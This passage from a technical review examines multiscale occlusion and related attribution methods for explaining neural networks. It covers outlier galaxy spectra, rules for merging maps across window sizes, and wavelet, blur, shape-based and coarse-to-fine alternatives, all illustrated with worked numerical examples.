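Even the intermediate setting varies across their examples. In a test of another way to alter the segments, they used 77 segments, each about 49 values wide, for two spectra, and 150 segments, each about 25 values wide, for a galaxy with strong emission lines. One compromise may work well for a particular spectrum, but the comparison is no reason to expect it to suit every kind of oddity.

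LIME did find a data-processing problem that resembles an accidental test. Before training the model, Ortiz and Boquien had cut a narrow range from every spectrum to remove a bright line from the night sky. In 133 of the 1,818 most anomalous galaxies, redshift had moved a strong oxygen line partly into this gap. The average explanations for these galaxies gave the damaged line the highest weight. The gap was about 22 values wide after correcting for redshift, so its location and width are known. However, the same line also dominated the explanations for a group of galaxies in which it was intact, so the high weight may partly reflect the line's strength and not just the damage.

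The two studies give good reason to think that wide segments hide narrow features. Standard occlusion with W = 64 could not separate the peaks in outlier 4, and LIME with 11 segments could not isolate specific features. Very narrow segments showed the split line most clearly in IMO but made LIME's map noisy. IMO measures each position directly instead of estimating hundreds of weights at once, so the noise in LIME is not a strong argument against small windows in IMO.

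The evidence that broad faults need wide windows is weaker. It comes mainly from the drop in outlier 4, because LIME's widest segments did not give the clearest map of the unusual continuum.

### Testing with planted anomalies

Researchers could measure these effects by adding anomalies of known position and width to ordinary spectra. In *SpecReX*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. They trained classifiers on simulated spectra in which one or two peaks at fixed positions determined the class and other peaks appeared at random positions as decoys. Because they knew where the informative peaks were, they could check whether an explanation highlighted them.

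The numerical score was the number of peaks in each explanation. In one class with a single informative peak, SpecReX returned 2.2 peaks on average, while three versions of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, each returned more than 270. The SpecReX maps were therefore much less cluttered, but the count doesn't measure whether the peaks were in the right place or had the right width. Blake and colleagues assessed that by looking at selected maps.

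*PUPAE* (2024) describes a method that compares an unusual time series with a normal one, tries occlusions of different lengths at different locations, and reports a location and a length. It calculates distances between the two series, so it explains how they differ rather than why a neural network gave a particular output. Its output would still be easy to check against a planted anomaly, because the correct location and length would be known.

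To test IMO, a researcher could start with ordinary DESI spectra and add split lines, jumps and gradual drops between 4 and 2,000 values wide. The researcher would adjust each anomaly until it lowered the log-probability by the same amount. Otherwise, a wide anomaly might be easier to find just because it had a larger effect. The adjustment would also exclude changes the encoder doesn't respond to.

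For each window size, the test could then count how often the highest score falls inside the planted anomaly. Scores from the unaltered spectra would set the threshold for a detection. If the best window size increased with the width of the anomaly, that would support the signal-to-noise argument. If W = 16 found nearly every anomaly, most users could reasonably use only that size.

Running ablation and inversion on the same spectra, with the same baselines and window sizes, would show how much each choice contributes. Adding a narrow and a broad anomaly to a single spectrum would also show whether one can hide the other, as might happen in outlier 4.

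The computation would be manageable. With adjacent blocks and ten baselines per spectrum, IMO would need about 104 million model runs for 1,000 altered spectra. That is half the earlier estimate for explaining the 200 catalogued outliers with 100 baselines each.

Planted anomalies can only represent oddities that someone has thought of. Melchior argues that outliers are by nature unexpected, so nobody can say what a complete set of them would contain. High accuracy on artificial steps and split lines would not guarantee the same accuracy on a new kind of galaxy, which is a good reason to test on the 200 real outliers as well.

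## Reading the scales separately or merging them

IMO produces six maps of one spectrum, and the user can read them side by side or merge them into one. Reading them side by side shows how features of different widths respond differently as the window widens. The table gives made-up scores for four features, with each window centred on the feature. The scores are total effects, not divided by window length.

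| Feature | W = 1 | W = 4 | W = 16 | W = 64 | W = 256 | W = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 values with an effect of 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 16 values at 0.4 each, beside 16 at −0.4 each | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 values that are unusual only as a whole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The single unusual value scores the same at every size because every larger window also contains it. A score that stays the same across sizes therefore suggests a narrow feature. The 64-value feature's score stops rising at W = 64, so the size at which a score levels off roughly indicates the feature's width. The 16-value feature's score peaks at W = 16 and then vanishes, because wider windows also include neighbouring values that cancel it.

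With division by window length, a score that persists across the sizes points to a broad feature instead.

A score that appears only at the largest window size is the hardest to interpret. It may come from a broad feature whose individual values have tiny effects, or from a pattern that is unusual only as a whole. It may also be an artefact, because the largest window puts more of the outlier into the spliced spectrum than smaller windows do.

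Adjacent blocks allow a simple check, because each full block of 1,024 values contains exactly four blocks of 256. In inverse occlusion, the wide block's score equals the sum of the four narrower scores plus any interactions that span more than one of them. Suppose the wide block scores 10. If the four narrower blocks score 2, 3, 2 and 3, their effects add up. If they score 0.25 each, the other 9 points come from the blocks in combination, which means either a pattern that is unusual as a whole or an artefact. Small differences between the wide score and the sum mean little, since four separate splices create eight artificial edges and one wide splice creates two.

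### The merged map in IMO

Shen and Melchior also merge the maps into one. At each position i, the merged score is a weighted average over the window sizes:

merged(i) = Σ [IMO_W(i) / σ_W(i)²] ÷ Σ [1 / σ_W(i)²].

IMO_W(i) is the average score over the baselines at window size W, and σ_W(i)² is the variance of the score across the baselines. A window size therefore gets a large weight when its score varies little across the baselines. According to Shen and Melchior, the merged map emphasises, at every position, "the window size for which the most significant discrepancies are found".

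The formula doesn't do this in general, because the weights depend only on the variance and not on the score itself. Suppose that at one position W = 1 has an average score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and W = 64 has an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The average is 1 standard deviation above zero at W = 1 and 4 standard deviations above zero at W = 64, so W = 64 shows the more significant discrepancy. The weights are 1/0.1² = 100 for W = 1 and 1/2² = 0.25 for W = 64, which gives

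merged = (100 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 8) / 100.25 ≈ 0.12.

The window size W = 64 gets 0.25% of the weight. Raising its average score from 8 to 80 would put that average 40 standard deviations from zero, but its weight would still be 0.25% and the merged score would rise only to 0.30. A window size whose scores are consistently near zero has a tiny variance and so gets a very large weight.

Dividing the scores by window length, as the IMO pseudocode does, gives W = 64 an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.031. The average is still 4 standard deviations from zero, but the weight is now 1,024, or 91% of the total. The change of units multiplied the weight by 64² without changing the significance, so the weight can't be a measure of significance.

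The choice of units can determine whether the merged map mainly represents the smallest windows or the largest. If the standard deviation of the total effect grows with √W, as in the additive noise model, the weights are as follows.

| W | Weight, total effect | Weight, effect per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 256 | 0.3% | 19% |
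| 1,024 | 0.07% | 75% |

Real scores may not follow this rule. The variance across baselines mostly reflects how much ordinary galaxies differ, and nobody has published how this variance grows with W. Shen and Melchior's claim holds when the window sizes have similar average scores, because the size with the smallest variance is then also the most significant.

### What inverse-variance averaging is for

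Medical researchers use the same inverse-variance weights to combine the results of several studies. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, explain that this is justified when independent studies all estimate the same effect without bias, because the weighted average then has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate.

Rice and colleagues also defend the formula when the effects differ. In one of their examples, six studies estimated how a gene variant is related to blood pressure, with results ranging from −0.13 to −0.96 mmHg per copy of the variant. The inverse-variance average, −0.45, still describes the combined population of the six studies, with larger and more informative studies counting for more. That average is useful only if someone is interested in that population.

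This case is harder to make for window sizes. The scores for W = 1 and W = 64 measure the effects of inserting two different segments, and their weighted average does not describe any combined population. Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether estimates differ by more than chance, is 15.6 for the total effects in the example. A value above 3.84 is evidence at the usual 5% level that two estimates measure different quantities.

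The formula makes good sense in one case, when a feature is uniform over at least 64 values and its effects add up. The effect per value is then the same at W = 1 and W = 64. The divided scores in the example, 0.1 and 0.125, fit this case, and Q falls to 0.06, so the merged score of 0.12 is a reasonable estimate of the effect per value. But a method for discovering unknown features can't assume that they are broad and uniform.

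The scores are not independent either, because the pseudocode uses the same baselines at every window size and each wide window contains the narrower ones. If the two total effects in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the merged score, which Shen and Melchior call the "minimum-variance combination", would have a variance of 0.0105, slightly more than the 0.01 for W = 1 alone.

### Why the emission line looks broader

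In the merged map of outlier 4, the Hα line looks broader than in the maps for small windows. Shen and Melchior attribute this to significant scores at several window sizes. A window of 64 values overlaps the line when its centre is up to 32 values (about 26 Å) away on either side. The map for W = 64 therefore has high scores well outside the line, and these raise the average there in the merged map.

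This broadening is weak evidence that the published map used scores divided by length. A one-value window placed twenty values from the line contains only ordinary light, so its score should be close to zero for every baseline, with very small variance. If the scores were total effects, W = 1 would probably get nearly all the weight there, and the line would stay narrow.

The double peak is clear only in the maps for the two smallest windows, and Shen and Melchior cite it as a reason to report every window size separately.

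### Plain averages

The simplest way to merge the maps is to give every window size the same weight. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues did this in *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features* (2018) to find which parts of a picture matter to the brain. They recorded EEG from six people looking at 2,000 pictures and trained a model to score how well a recording matches a picture. They then blacked out square patches 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65 pixels wide around each pixel, measured the drop in the score for each size and added up the six drops. They rescaled the total for display but did not rescale the drops before adding them.

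Palazzo and colleagues compared the summed maps with eye movements recorded from the same six people. They scored the maps by their average value at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The summed maps scored 0.94. Maps made with the same six patch sizes scored 0.50 when the researchers measured the drop in an ordinary image classifier's output, so the model being explained made a large difference. They report no scores for individual patch sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether merging helped.

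Re Depaolini and Hasson, in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, adapted this procedure to networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They averaged the drop in predicted authenticity over patches of 3, 17 and 65 pixels, again without first rescaling the results for each size.

The largest patch can easily dominate an average like this. The three patches cover 9, 289 and 4,225 pixels. If every pixel in a large uniform region contributed equally and the effects added up, the 65-pixel patch would supply 93% of the merged score and the 3-pixel patch 0.2%. In Palazzo and colleagues' sum of six sizes, the 65-pixel patch would supply 74%. Real networks are not additive, but scores also grew with patch size in the flood images.

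Small patches can still matter when the feature is small. Suppose the network responds to a detail 3 pixels wide, and any patch that covers the detail lowers the output by 1. At the centre of the detail, all three patches score 1, so the average is 1. Twenty pixels away, only the 65-pixel patch covers the detail, so the average is a third. The merged map shows a sharp peak on a wide plateau, and a reader could mistake the plateau for a second, broader feature.

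Merging also makes it harder to find out why maps disagree. Re Depaolini and Hasson compared the merged maps of six network designs and found average correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between two closely related designs. They suggest that the fine detail in the maps may have lowered the correlations. Comparing the maps separately for each patch size would test this. If the maps correlated with 65-pixel patches but not with 3-pixel ones, the networks would be using the same regions and differing only in the details.

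Jespersen, Melchior and colleagues also used a plain average in a later paper, *The Optical and Infrared Are Connected* (2025). They trained a small network to predict a galaxy's infrared brightness from its visible-light spectrum. To find which parts of the spectrum mattered, they replaced sections of various lengths with noise and averaged the network's response over the lengths. They call using several lengths "ad hoc" because it is unclear in advance how to combine information from different scales.

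The plain average worked reasonably well for Jespersen and colleagues' purpose. Their maps showed narrow lines of hydrogen, oxygen, calcium, strontium and iron, so averaging had not hidden the small features. But they wanted to know what matters across whole groups of galaxies, and a summary suits that aim better than it suits explaining a single outlier. Their maps for galaxies that have stopped forming stars also contained features near 8,700 Å that they could not explain. A separate map for each window length might at least show how wide those features are.

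### Putting the maps on a common scale

Rescaling each map before averaging keeps the one with the largest numbers from dominating. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, studied this for maps from seven attribution methods. Without rescaling, the method with the largest values dominated the average. They then compared four ways of rescaling a map:

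- stretching its values to run from 0 to 1;
- subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z-scores;
- dividing by the sum of its absolute values;
- dividing by the square root of the sum of its squared values.

Stretching the maps to the range from 0 to 1 did best on the insertion test, and dividing by either sum did best on the deletion test. Mahlau and Nolde recommend z-scores because they came close to the best result on both tests. The average of the seven rescaled maps beat every individual map on the insertion test and came close to the best on the deletion test. This is good evidence that merging can help when the maps are different estimates of the same thing. Maps for different window sizes measure different things, so the result may not apply to them.

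Rescaling also removes real differences in strength between the maps. If the W = 1 map contains only faint noise and the W = 64 map contains a strong feature, z-scores give both maps the same spread, so the noise counts as much as the feature.

*Saliency maps on image hierarchies* (2015) avoids this in its method for finding the regions of a picture that stand out from their surroundings. The method rescales all the levels of detail together, using the lowest and highest values found at any level, so that their original strengths remain comparable. For occlusion, though, the same rescaling would leave the largest window as dominant as before.

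A better divisor would be the typical spread of scores for ordinary spectra at the same window size. A map of faint noise would then stay faint, and a wide window would not score highly for effects it also has on ordinary spectra.

### Taking the largest standardised score

Another rule, which matches Shen and Melchior's sentence, divides the average score for each window size by its standard deviation across baselines and keeps the largest result. In the earlier example, the standardised scores are 1 for W = 1 and 4 for W = 64, so the rule picks W = 64. Dividing the scores by window length first makes no difference, because it changes the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. The next table applies the rules to that example.

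| Rule | Weight on W = 64 | Merged score | Part of the score from W = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance, total effect | 0.25% | 0.12 | 17% |
| Inverse variance, effect per value | 91% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Plain average, total effect | 50% | 4.05 | 99% |
| Plain average, effect per value | 50% | 0.11 | 56% |
| Largest standardised score | 100% | 4 standard deviations | 100% |

Taking the maximum also avoids some of the smoothing that averaging causes. *Zoom-CAM* (2020) uses it for this reason when merging maps from different layers of an image network. It rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1 and keeps the highest value at every pixel. However, Mahlau and Nolde found that neither the maximum nor any other percentile beat the plain average on the insertion test.

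Their best rule, almost the opposite of a maximum, averaged the maps and subtracted half the standard deviation between them, which lowers the score of any pixel on which the methods disagree. That is sensible for seven methods meant to measure the same thing. With window sizes, disagreement is often the useful information, and this rule would lower the score of a split line that shows up only in small windows.

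Using the largest standardised score also has two problems. If all the baselines give nearly the same score, the standard deviation is close to zero and even a trivial effect gets a very large standardised score, so the user needs to set a minimum for the divisor. The largest of several noisy scores is also higher than a typical one. With six independent scores from a standard normal distribution, the largest averages 1.27, even though each score has a mean of 0.

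This rule doesn't prevent the broadening either. At a position twenty values away from a narrow line, a window with W = 1 misses the line but one with W = 64 still covers it, so the rule keeps the score for W = 64. Showing the chosen window size beside each score, for example as a colour, would at least let readers see how precisely the map locates the feature.

### Leaving the choice to the user

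Shen and Melchior compute every window size so that users can decide which features are relevant. In *PAMI*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show a network one part of the input and blur the rest. They also leave the choice to users, advising them to pick one suitable window size, or several if they want explanations at several scales. Keeping the scales separate retains all the information, and someone who knows the subject may recognise a meaningful pattern that no merging rule would preserve.

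It also gives the user many chances to mistake noise for a real peak. With adjacent blocks, the six maps of a DESI spectrum contain about 10,400 scores. If these were independent, normally distributed noise, about 14 would lie more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, so a user who looked only for peaks of that height would find some even in an ordinary spectrum.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, a single map with W = 1 needs a threshold of 4.36 standard deviations. Testing all six sizes raises the threshold only to 4.43, because most of the tests come from positions at W = 1. This agrees with the result from scan statistics that trying many widths requires only a slightly higher threshold.

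However, using one threshold for every size is stricter than necessary for the wide windows. If each size instead gets an equal share of the 5% risk, the threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations for W = 1, 3.8 for W = 64 and 3.1 for W = 1,024. Someone who chose W = 64 beforehand would need only 3.35.

Researchers already make such corrections elsewhere in this field. Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated 48 correlations between the consistency of their explanations and people's ratings of the pictures. If there were no real relationships, about two correlations would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they separately marked those that passed a stricter threshold. The same reasoning applies when testing thousands of occlusion scores.

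A formal threshold doesn't help if the user judges the maps by eye. Mahlau and Nolde warn that people comparing explanations tend to favour the ones that confirm what they already believe. Suppose a meaningless map has a 10% chance of resembling what the user expects. With six independent maps, the chance that at least one does is 47%. Maps from the same spectrum are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

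### Practical safeguards

Publishing the whole stack is the easiest safeguard, since IMO has already computed it. Readers can then see whether a feature appears at neighbouring window sizes and whether less convincing maps have been left out. The maps should be labelled as showing either total effects or effects per value, and a merged map should appear beside the separate ones.

Fixing the reading rule before looking at the maps limits users' freedom to choose whichever reading they prefer. For example, a user could decide to report every position that passes the threshold for its window size, and to locate the feature with the smallest window that passes. Comparing a wide block with the four blocks inside it could then show whether the wider window adds anything. Anything else the user notices afterwards is still worth reporting, but as a suggestion to test on other spectra.

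The thresholds should come from ordinary inputs, because occlusion scores may not follow a bell curve. A user could extend the control described earlier to 1,000 ordinary spectra at the outlier's redshift and record the highest score in each map. For each window size, the threshold would be the score that only about 8 of the 1,000 spectra exceed. With six sizes, the chance that an ordinary spectrum exceeds at least one threshold would be at most about 5%. Thresholds set this way account for overlapping windows, correlated scores and the usual effects of splicing.

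This calibration takes as many model runs as the test with 1,000 planted anomalies, but the user can reuse the thresholds for other outliers at a similar redshift, so the computation is easier to justify for a catalogue than for a single galaxy. After calibration, a high score would mean that the segment is more unusual than segments in ordinary spectra. The score could still overstate the effect of a wide window, because ordinary spectra don't show how the model behaves when a large part of its input comes from an outlier.

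## Other methods that do not fix the scale

Multiscale Occlusion covers several scales by repeating the same measurement with windows of different sizes. Other attribution methods blur the input by varying amounts, split it into wavelets, use regions that follow shapes in the image, or start with large regions and divide only those that seem to matter. Most of these methods need far fewer model runs, but each can miss features that repeating the measurement at every window size would show.

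### Blurring the input by degrees

Blurring removes small details first and large shapes last, so the amount of blur at which a model stops recognising an object roughly indicates the size of the relevant features. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) uses this in an attribution method called Blur Integrated Gradients. The method starts with a picture too blurred to recognise, sharpens it in small steps and records how the change in each pixel affects the output.

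Let L(x, y, α) be the brightness of the pixel at (x, y) after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A larger α spreads the average over a wider area, and α = 0 gives the original picture. If F is the model's output, the score of a pixel is

BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ (∂F/∂L) × (∂L/∂α) dα, from α = ∞ down to α = 0.

At each level of blur, the method multiplies the output's sensitivity to a pixel by how fast that pixel changes as the blur changes. In practice, the user picks a largest blur and a number of steps, and a computer adds up the products.

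The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the original and the fully blurred picture. Similarly, the scores collected over any part of the path add up to the change in output over that part. Suppose the probability of "bridge" is 0.02 for the fully blurred picture, 0.10 at a blur width of 6 pixels, 0.75 at 3 pixels and 0.95 for the sharp picture. The scores collected between widths 6 and 3 then add up to 0.65, which is 70% of the total. The gradients show where in the picture the evidence is, but a user who only wants to know the scale could get these numbers by just running the model on blurred copies.

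Xu and colleagues applied the method to Inception-ResNet-v2, a network that classifies photographs. The prediction "steel arch bridge" formed mostly as the blur width fell from 6 to 3, and "maltese dog" mostly as it fell from 3 to 0. The photographs show dogs and bridges at about the same size, so object size doesn't explain the difference. They explain it by saying that the network needs fine detail to tell dog breeds apart. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the result, not a test on a network whose preferred scale was already known.

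A picture of an eggnog container gave a better check. Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the container's label, while two other methods highlighted its top. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label probably mattered.

In theory, blurring avoids artefacts such as the edges of a grey patch or a spliced segment. It satisfies an axiom called causality, which requires that local peaks in brightness never get higher and local dips never get deeper as the blur increases. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only blur that satisfies this axiom, treats all directions and scales alike, and changes smoothly with scale. Fading a picture in from random noise breaks the axiom because the noise has peaks of its own. When Xu and colleagues used noise as the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients, the map for a starfish marked areas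 outside the starfish.

The axiom does not rule out new peaks in two dimensions. Blurring can still turn one peak into two by wearing away a narrow ridge between them, although no existing peak gets higher. The axiom also does not cover the model, and a heavily blurred photograph may still be an off-distribution input for a network trained on sharp ones.

Blur width is also an imperfect measure of feature width. The blur needed to destroy a feature depends on its contrast, so a faint, wide pattern can disappear as early as a strong, narrow one. The order in which features appear affects their credit too. Suppose a network can recognise a bridge from either its outline or its railings. As the picture sharpens, the outline appears first and raises the output, so the railings add nothing and get no credit. Inverse occlusion with a small window could find the railings, because it would insert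 them into a baseline without the outline.

For a galaxy spectrum, the largest blur would have to be wide enough to erase the broadest fault. The blue arm in outlier 4 covers about 2,750 values, so a blur a few hundred values wide would leave much of its fault in place, and the method would not test whether the remaining part mattered.

### Attribution to wavelets

A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a set of contrasts, each with its own position and width. The simplest version uses Haar wavelets, which compare neighbouring averages. In the signal 8, 6, 1, 1, the first pair has a mean of 7 and a half-difference of 1, and the second has a mean of 1 and a half-difference of 0. The two means, 7 and 1, have a mean of 4 and a half-difference of 3. The four coefficients are therefore 4 (the overall level), 3 (the contrast between the halves), and 1 and 0 (the contrasts within each pair). The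 signal can be recovered exactly from these coefficients. For example, the first value is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

Changing a coefficient affects only one scale. Changing the broad contrast from 3 to 0 gives the signal 5, 3, 4, 4. The two halves now have the same average, but the step from the first value to the second is still 2. Replacing the first two values of the original signal with zeros gives 0, 0, 1, 1, which removes the small step but also changes the broad contrast from 3 to −0.5.

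IMO borrows the range of widths from wavelets but works like the second operation, because each window inserts everything it covers. A single unusual value can therefore score highly at every window size, whereas in a wavelet transform it appears mainly in the finest contrasts. The transform also has no more coefficients than the signal has values, about 7,800 for a DESI spectrum. But a wavelet score is harder to interpret, because it measures how much a contrast matters and doesn't directly show what would happen if a stretch of the input were missing.

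### Solar panels seen from above

The Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM) needs only the model's outputs. It divides the wavelet coefficients of an image into groups, alters random combinations of the groups and runs the model on each altered image. Each group's score is a Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that comes from that group. A share can't be negative, so, unlike occlusion, WCAM doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

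In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) used WCAM on a network that finds rooftop solar panels in aerial pictures. These pictures suit the method because every pixel covers a known distance on the ground. At 10 centimetres per pixel, details 1 to 2 pixels wide are 10 to 20 centimetres across, so an expert can judge which real objects a scale could contain. In one picture, the panel mattered at three scales, while a swimming pool mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels. Kasmi and colleagues concluded that the network responded to everything from details within the panel's modules to the whole group of modules. An ordinary heatmap would have marked both the panel and the pool without showing the scales at which each mattered.

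The study examined why the network failed on pictures from another provider. On these pictures, the network missed 68% of the panels, and its F1 score, which combines missed panels and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect performance, fell from 0.98 to 0.46. For one panel that the network no longer recognised, the WCAM map showed importance had spread to other details 2 to 8 pixels wide.

In a separate analysis of 4,321 pictures, the predicted probability changed more when the two providers' pictures of a scene were less similar at scales above 8 pixels. The correlation between similarity and change was −0.41. Training on blurred pictures with altered wavelet coefficients raised the F1 score on the new provider's pictures from 0.44 to 0.58. These results fit the diagnosis that the network depended on details that vary between providers, but they don't show whether individual WCAM maps are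 accurate.

Knowing the scale doesn't necessarily make the location more accurate. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* compares WCAM with plain occlusion on photographs classified by ResNet-50. WCAM did slightly better on the deletion test (0.182 against 0.192, where lower is better) and slightly worse on the insertion test (0.649 against 0.655, where higher is better). WCAM used 6,288 model runs per picture, while occlusion used 50. Both tests measure only how well a map locates the important areas, so separating the scales doesn't in itself improve WCAM's scores.

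### A faster version with gradients

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) replaces the thousands of altered images with gradients. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute how the output changes with each wavelet coefficient. If z holds the coefficients and W⁻¹ rebuilds the input from them, the basic score is

|∂f(W⁻¹(z)) / ∂z|.

Computing the gradient of the output with respect to the input takes one backward pass through the network. To reduce noise, the user can average the gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a path from a baseline to the input.

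The function a − b from the mathematics section shows how the change of units can help. An occlusion window covering both inputs gave a score of 0. In terms of the mean m = (a + b)/2 and the half-difference h = (a − b)/2, the function is 2h. Its gradient is 0 for m and 2 for h, so the wavelet map shows that the output depends on the difference between the inputs and not on their overall level.

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM against four other gradient-based methods on photographs, sounds and three-dimensional medical images. On 1,000 photographs, the path version scored 0.447 on insertion and 0.049 on deletion, while the best results from the other methods were 0.364 and 0.113. Results on the other data were mixed. On the medical images, WAM had the best deletion score, but plain gradients did better on insertion (0.751 against 0.719). On 400 sound clips, WAM was well ahead on insertion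 (0.436 against 0.274) but much worse than ordinary integrated gradients on deletion (0.260 against 0.047).

The best evidence for WAM's scales comes from a comparison of four ResNets. Earlier studies had filtered bands of detail out of images and found that networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes rely less on fine detail than ordinary ones. Kasmi and colleagues added up WAM's scores at each scale over 1,000 photographs and found the same pattern when they compared three such networks with an ordinary one. This supports using WAM to compare networks, although an average over that many photographs can be right even when many of the individual maps are wrong.

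The user must still choose the type of wavelet, which determines the patterns the map can show. The usual transform places its wavelets on a fixed grid, so a feature that crosses a boundary spreads over several coefficients, much as adjacent blocks split a feature in IMO. Plain gradients can also miss redundant evidence, whatever the units.

### Pieces taken from the picture

Unlike square patches, superpixels follow the edges in a picture, but the user still has to decide how many to use. The Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid (MFPP) divides the picture into superpixels of several sizes and hides random combinations of them, so the user doesn't have to choose a single number. However, it produces only one map, so a reader can't tell which sizes were responsible for a high score.

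In *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), the picture also determines the size of the pieces. The method uses the Tree of Shapes, which contains every connected region that is darker or brighter than a given brightness level, for all levels, with any holes filled. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. MorphoSHAP then hides up to 1,024 combinations of shapes behind mid-grey to estimate a Shapley value for each shape.

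Each shape also gets a geometric label, such as "circle" or "elongated", and one of eight size classes, which run from below 1% of the picture to at least 50%. This approach suits the tennis balls in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because a bright ball on a black background is a connected shape whether it covers 0.6% of the picture or 11%. The user therefore doesn't need a patch of the right size.

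Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP on five datasets with three network designs. The table compares its average scores with the best score among ten other methods.

| Dataset | Insertion, MorphoSHAP | Insertion, best other | Deletion, MorphoSHAP | Deletion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.126 | 0.144 |
| Satellite images | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
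| Galaxies | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| Birds | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Tissue | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

These numbers probably make MorphoSHAP look better than it is. The tests insert and delete each method's own units, and one shape can cover more than half the picture, while one of 50 superpixels covers about 2%. A method that restores half the picture in its first step should get a high insertion score even if it ranks the shapes only moderately well. Restoring the same number of pixels at each step would give a fairer comparison.

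In a study, 43 participants saw only the parts of a photograph that a method had selected and guessed the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM (a heatmap made from a network's internal activations and gradients) and 85.6% with a method that builds a tree of regions. When they saw the explanations side by side, they preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials. The study measured how readable the explanations were, which does not show whether they were right about the model.

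MorphoSHAP also discards part of its hierarchy. To limit the number of shapes, it sorts them by area and drops any that overlap the ones already kept by more than 50%. If it keeps the largest shapes first, it drops a car's wheel, because the whole wheel overlaps the car. A stack of windows would still test the wheel separately.

The method also derives its shapes from brightness alone, before running the model. If an object has the same brightness as its background, or the network relies on texture, the method may have no suitable shape to test. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak on fine textures.

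In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) instead adjust a smooth closed outline. They blur everything outside it and use gradients to find a small region that keeps the network's internal representation close to the original. They can also fix the region's area at values from 10% to 70% of the picture and plot how the predicted probability changes as the area changes, which gives some of the information in a scale stack.

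On 100 photographs classified by ResNet-50, 78% of the importance fell within the annotated object, compared with 81% for Extremal Perturbation, which fits a less restricted mask. A test of how well the map predicts the effect of removing regions gave a correlation of only 0.05. The outline favours round, compact regions, so it fits elongated objects poorly.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Very large pictures make the cost of small windows prohibitive. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* introduces Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), which uses small windows only where larger ones have had an effect:

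1. Divide the picture into 16 squares and hide each in turn behind a coarse average of its own pixels.
2. Record the change in output for each square.
3. Split every square whose change, positive or negative, is more than a quarter of the largest change at that level.
4. Test the four parts of each split square and repeat until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide.
5. Hide 127 random combinations of larger squares and use a regression to rank the areas that the search did not refine.

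The first two steps take 17 runs, including one for the original picture, and each split adds four. If the search splits at most k squares at each level and the picture is L pixels wide, its cost is at most

17 + 4k × log₂(L/32),

with the logarithm rounded up. For L = 8,192, the search has eight levels. If it splits one square at each, it takes 17 + 32 = 49 runs, and the random combinations bring the total to 176. Hiding every 8-pixel square separately would take more than a million. Doubling the picture's width adds only one level to the search, but evidence spread over the whole picture would make k large and remove much of the saving.

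The tests on artificial pictures match the formula. Each picture contained one checkerboard target among other patterns, and doubling the picture's width added 4.7 runs on average. WaFR placed its highest score on the target at least 99.5% of the time at every width up to 8,192 pixels. With about the same number of runs, plain occlusion succeeded in 47% of pictures 512 pixels wide and fewer than 1% of those 8,192 pixels wide, because its patches had to grow with the picture.

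### Tumours in gigapixel slides

The most demanding test used microscope slides of lymph nodes, some more than 100,000 pixels wide. The score was AUROC, the chance that a map ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal patch nearby, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. WaFR scored 0.949 with a median of 176 runs, and plain occlusion scored 0.625 with 50.

That comparison puts occlusion at a disadvantage, because 50 runs allow only 49 very large patches. A second test, on ten slides with another classifier, also hid every 224-pixel patch in turn.

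| Method | Median runs | AUROC | Highest-ranked patch in tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with 49 large patches | 50 | 0.696 | 22% |
| Hiding every small patch in turn | 18,299 | 0.561 | 100% |
| WaFR | 200 | 0.939 | 100% |

Hiding small patches always found one tumour patch but ranked the others little better than chance. This is probably because a tumour covers many patches, so hiding one leaves plenty of evidence, as with the plateau in the first section. Hiding large patches detected the tumour more broadly but rarely pinpointed it. This is some of the best evidence outside astronomy that neither small nor large windows are enough alone, although it covers only ten slides.

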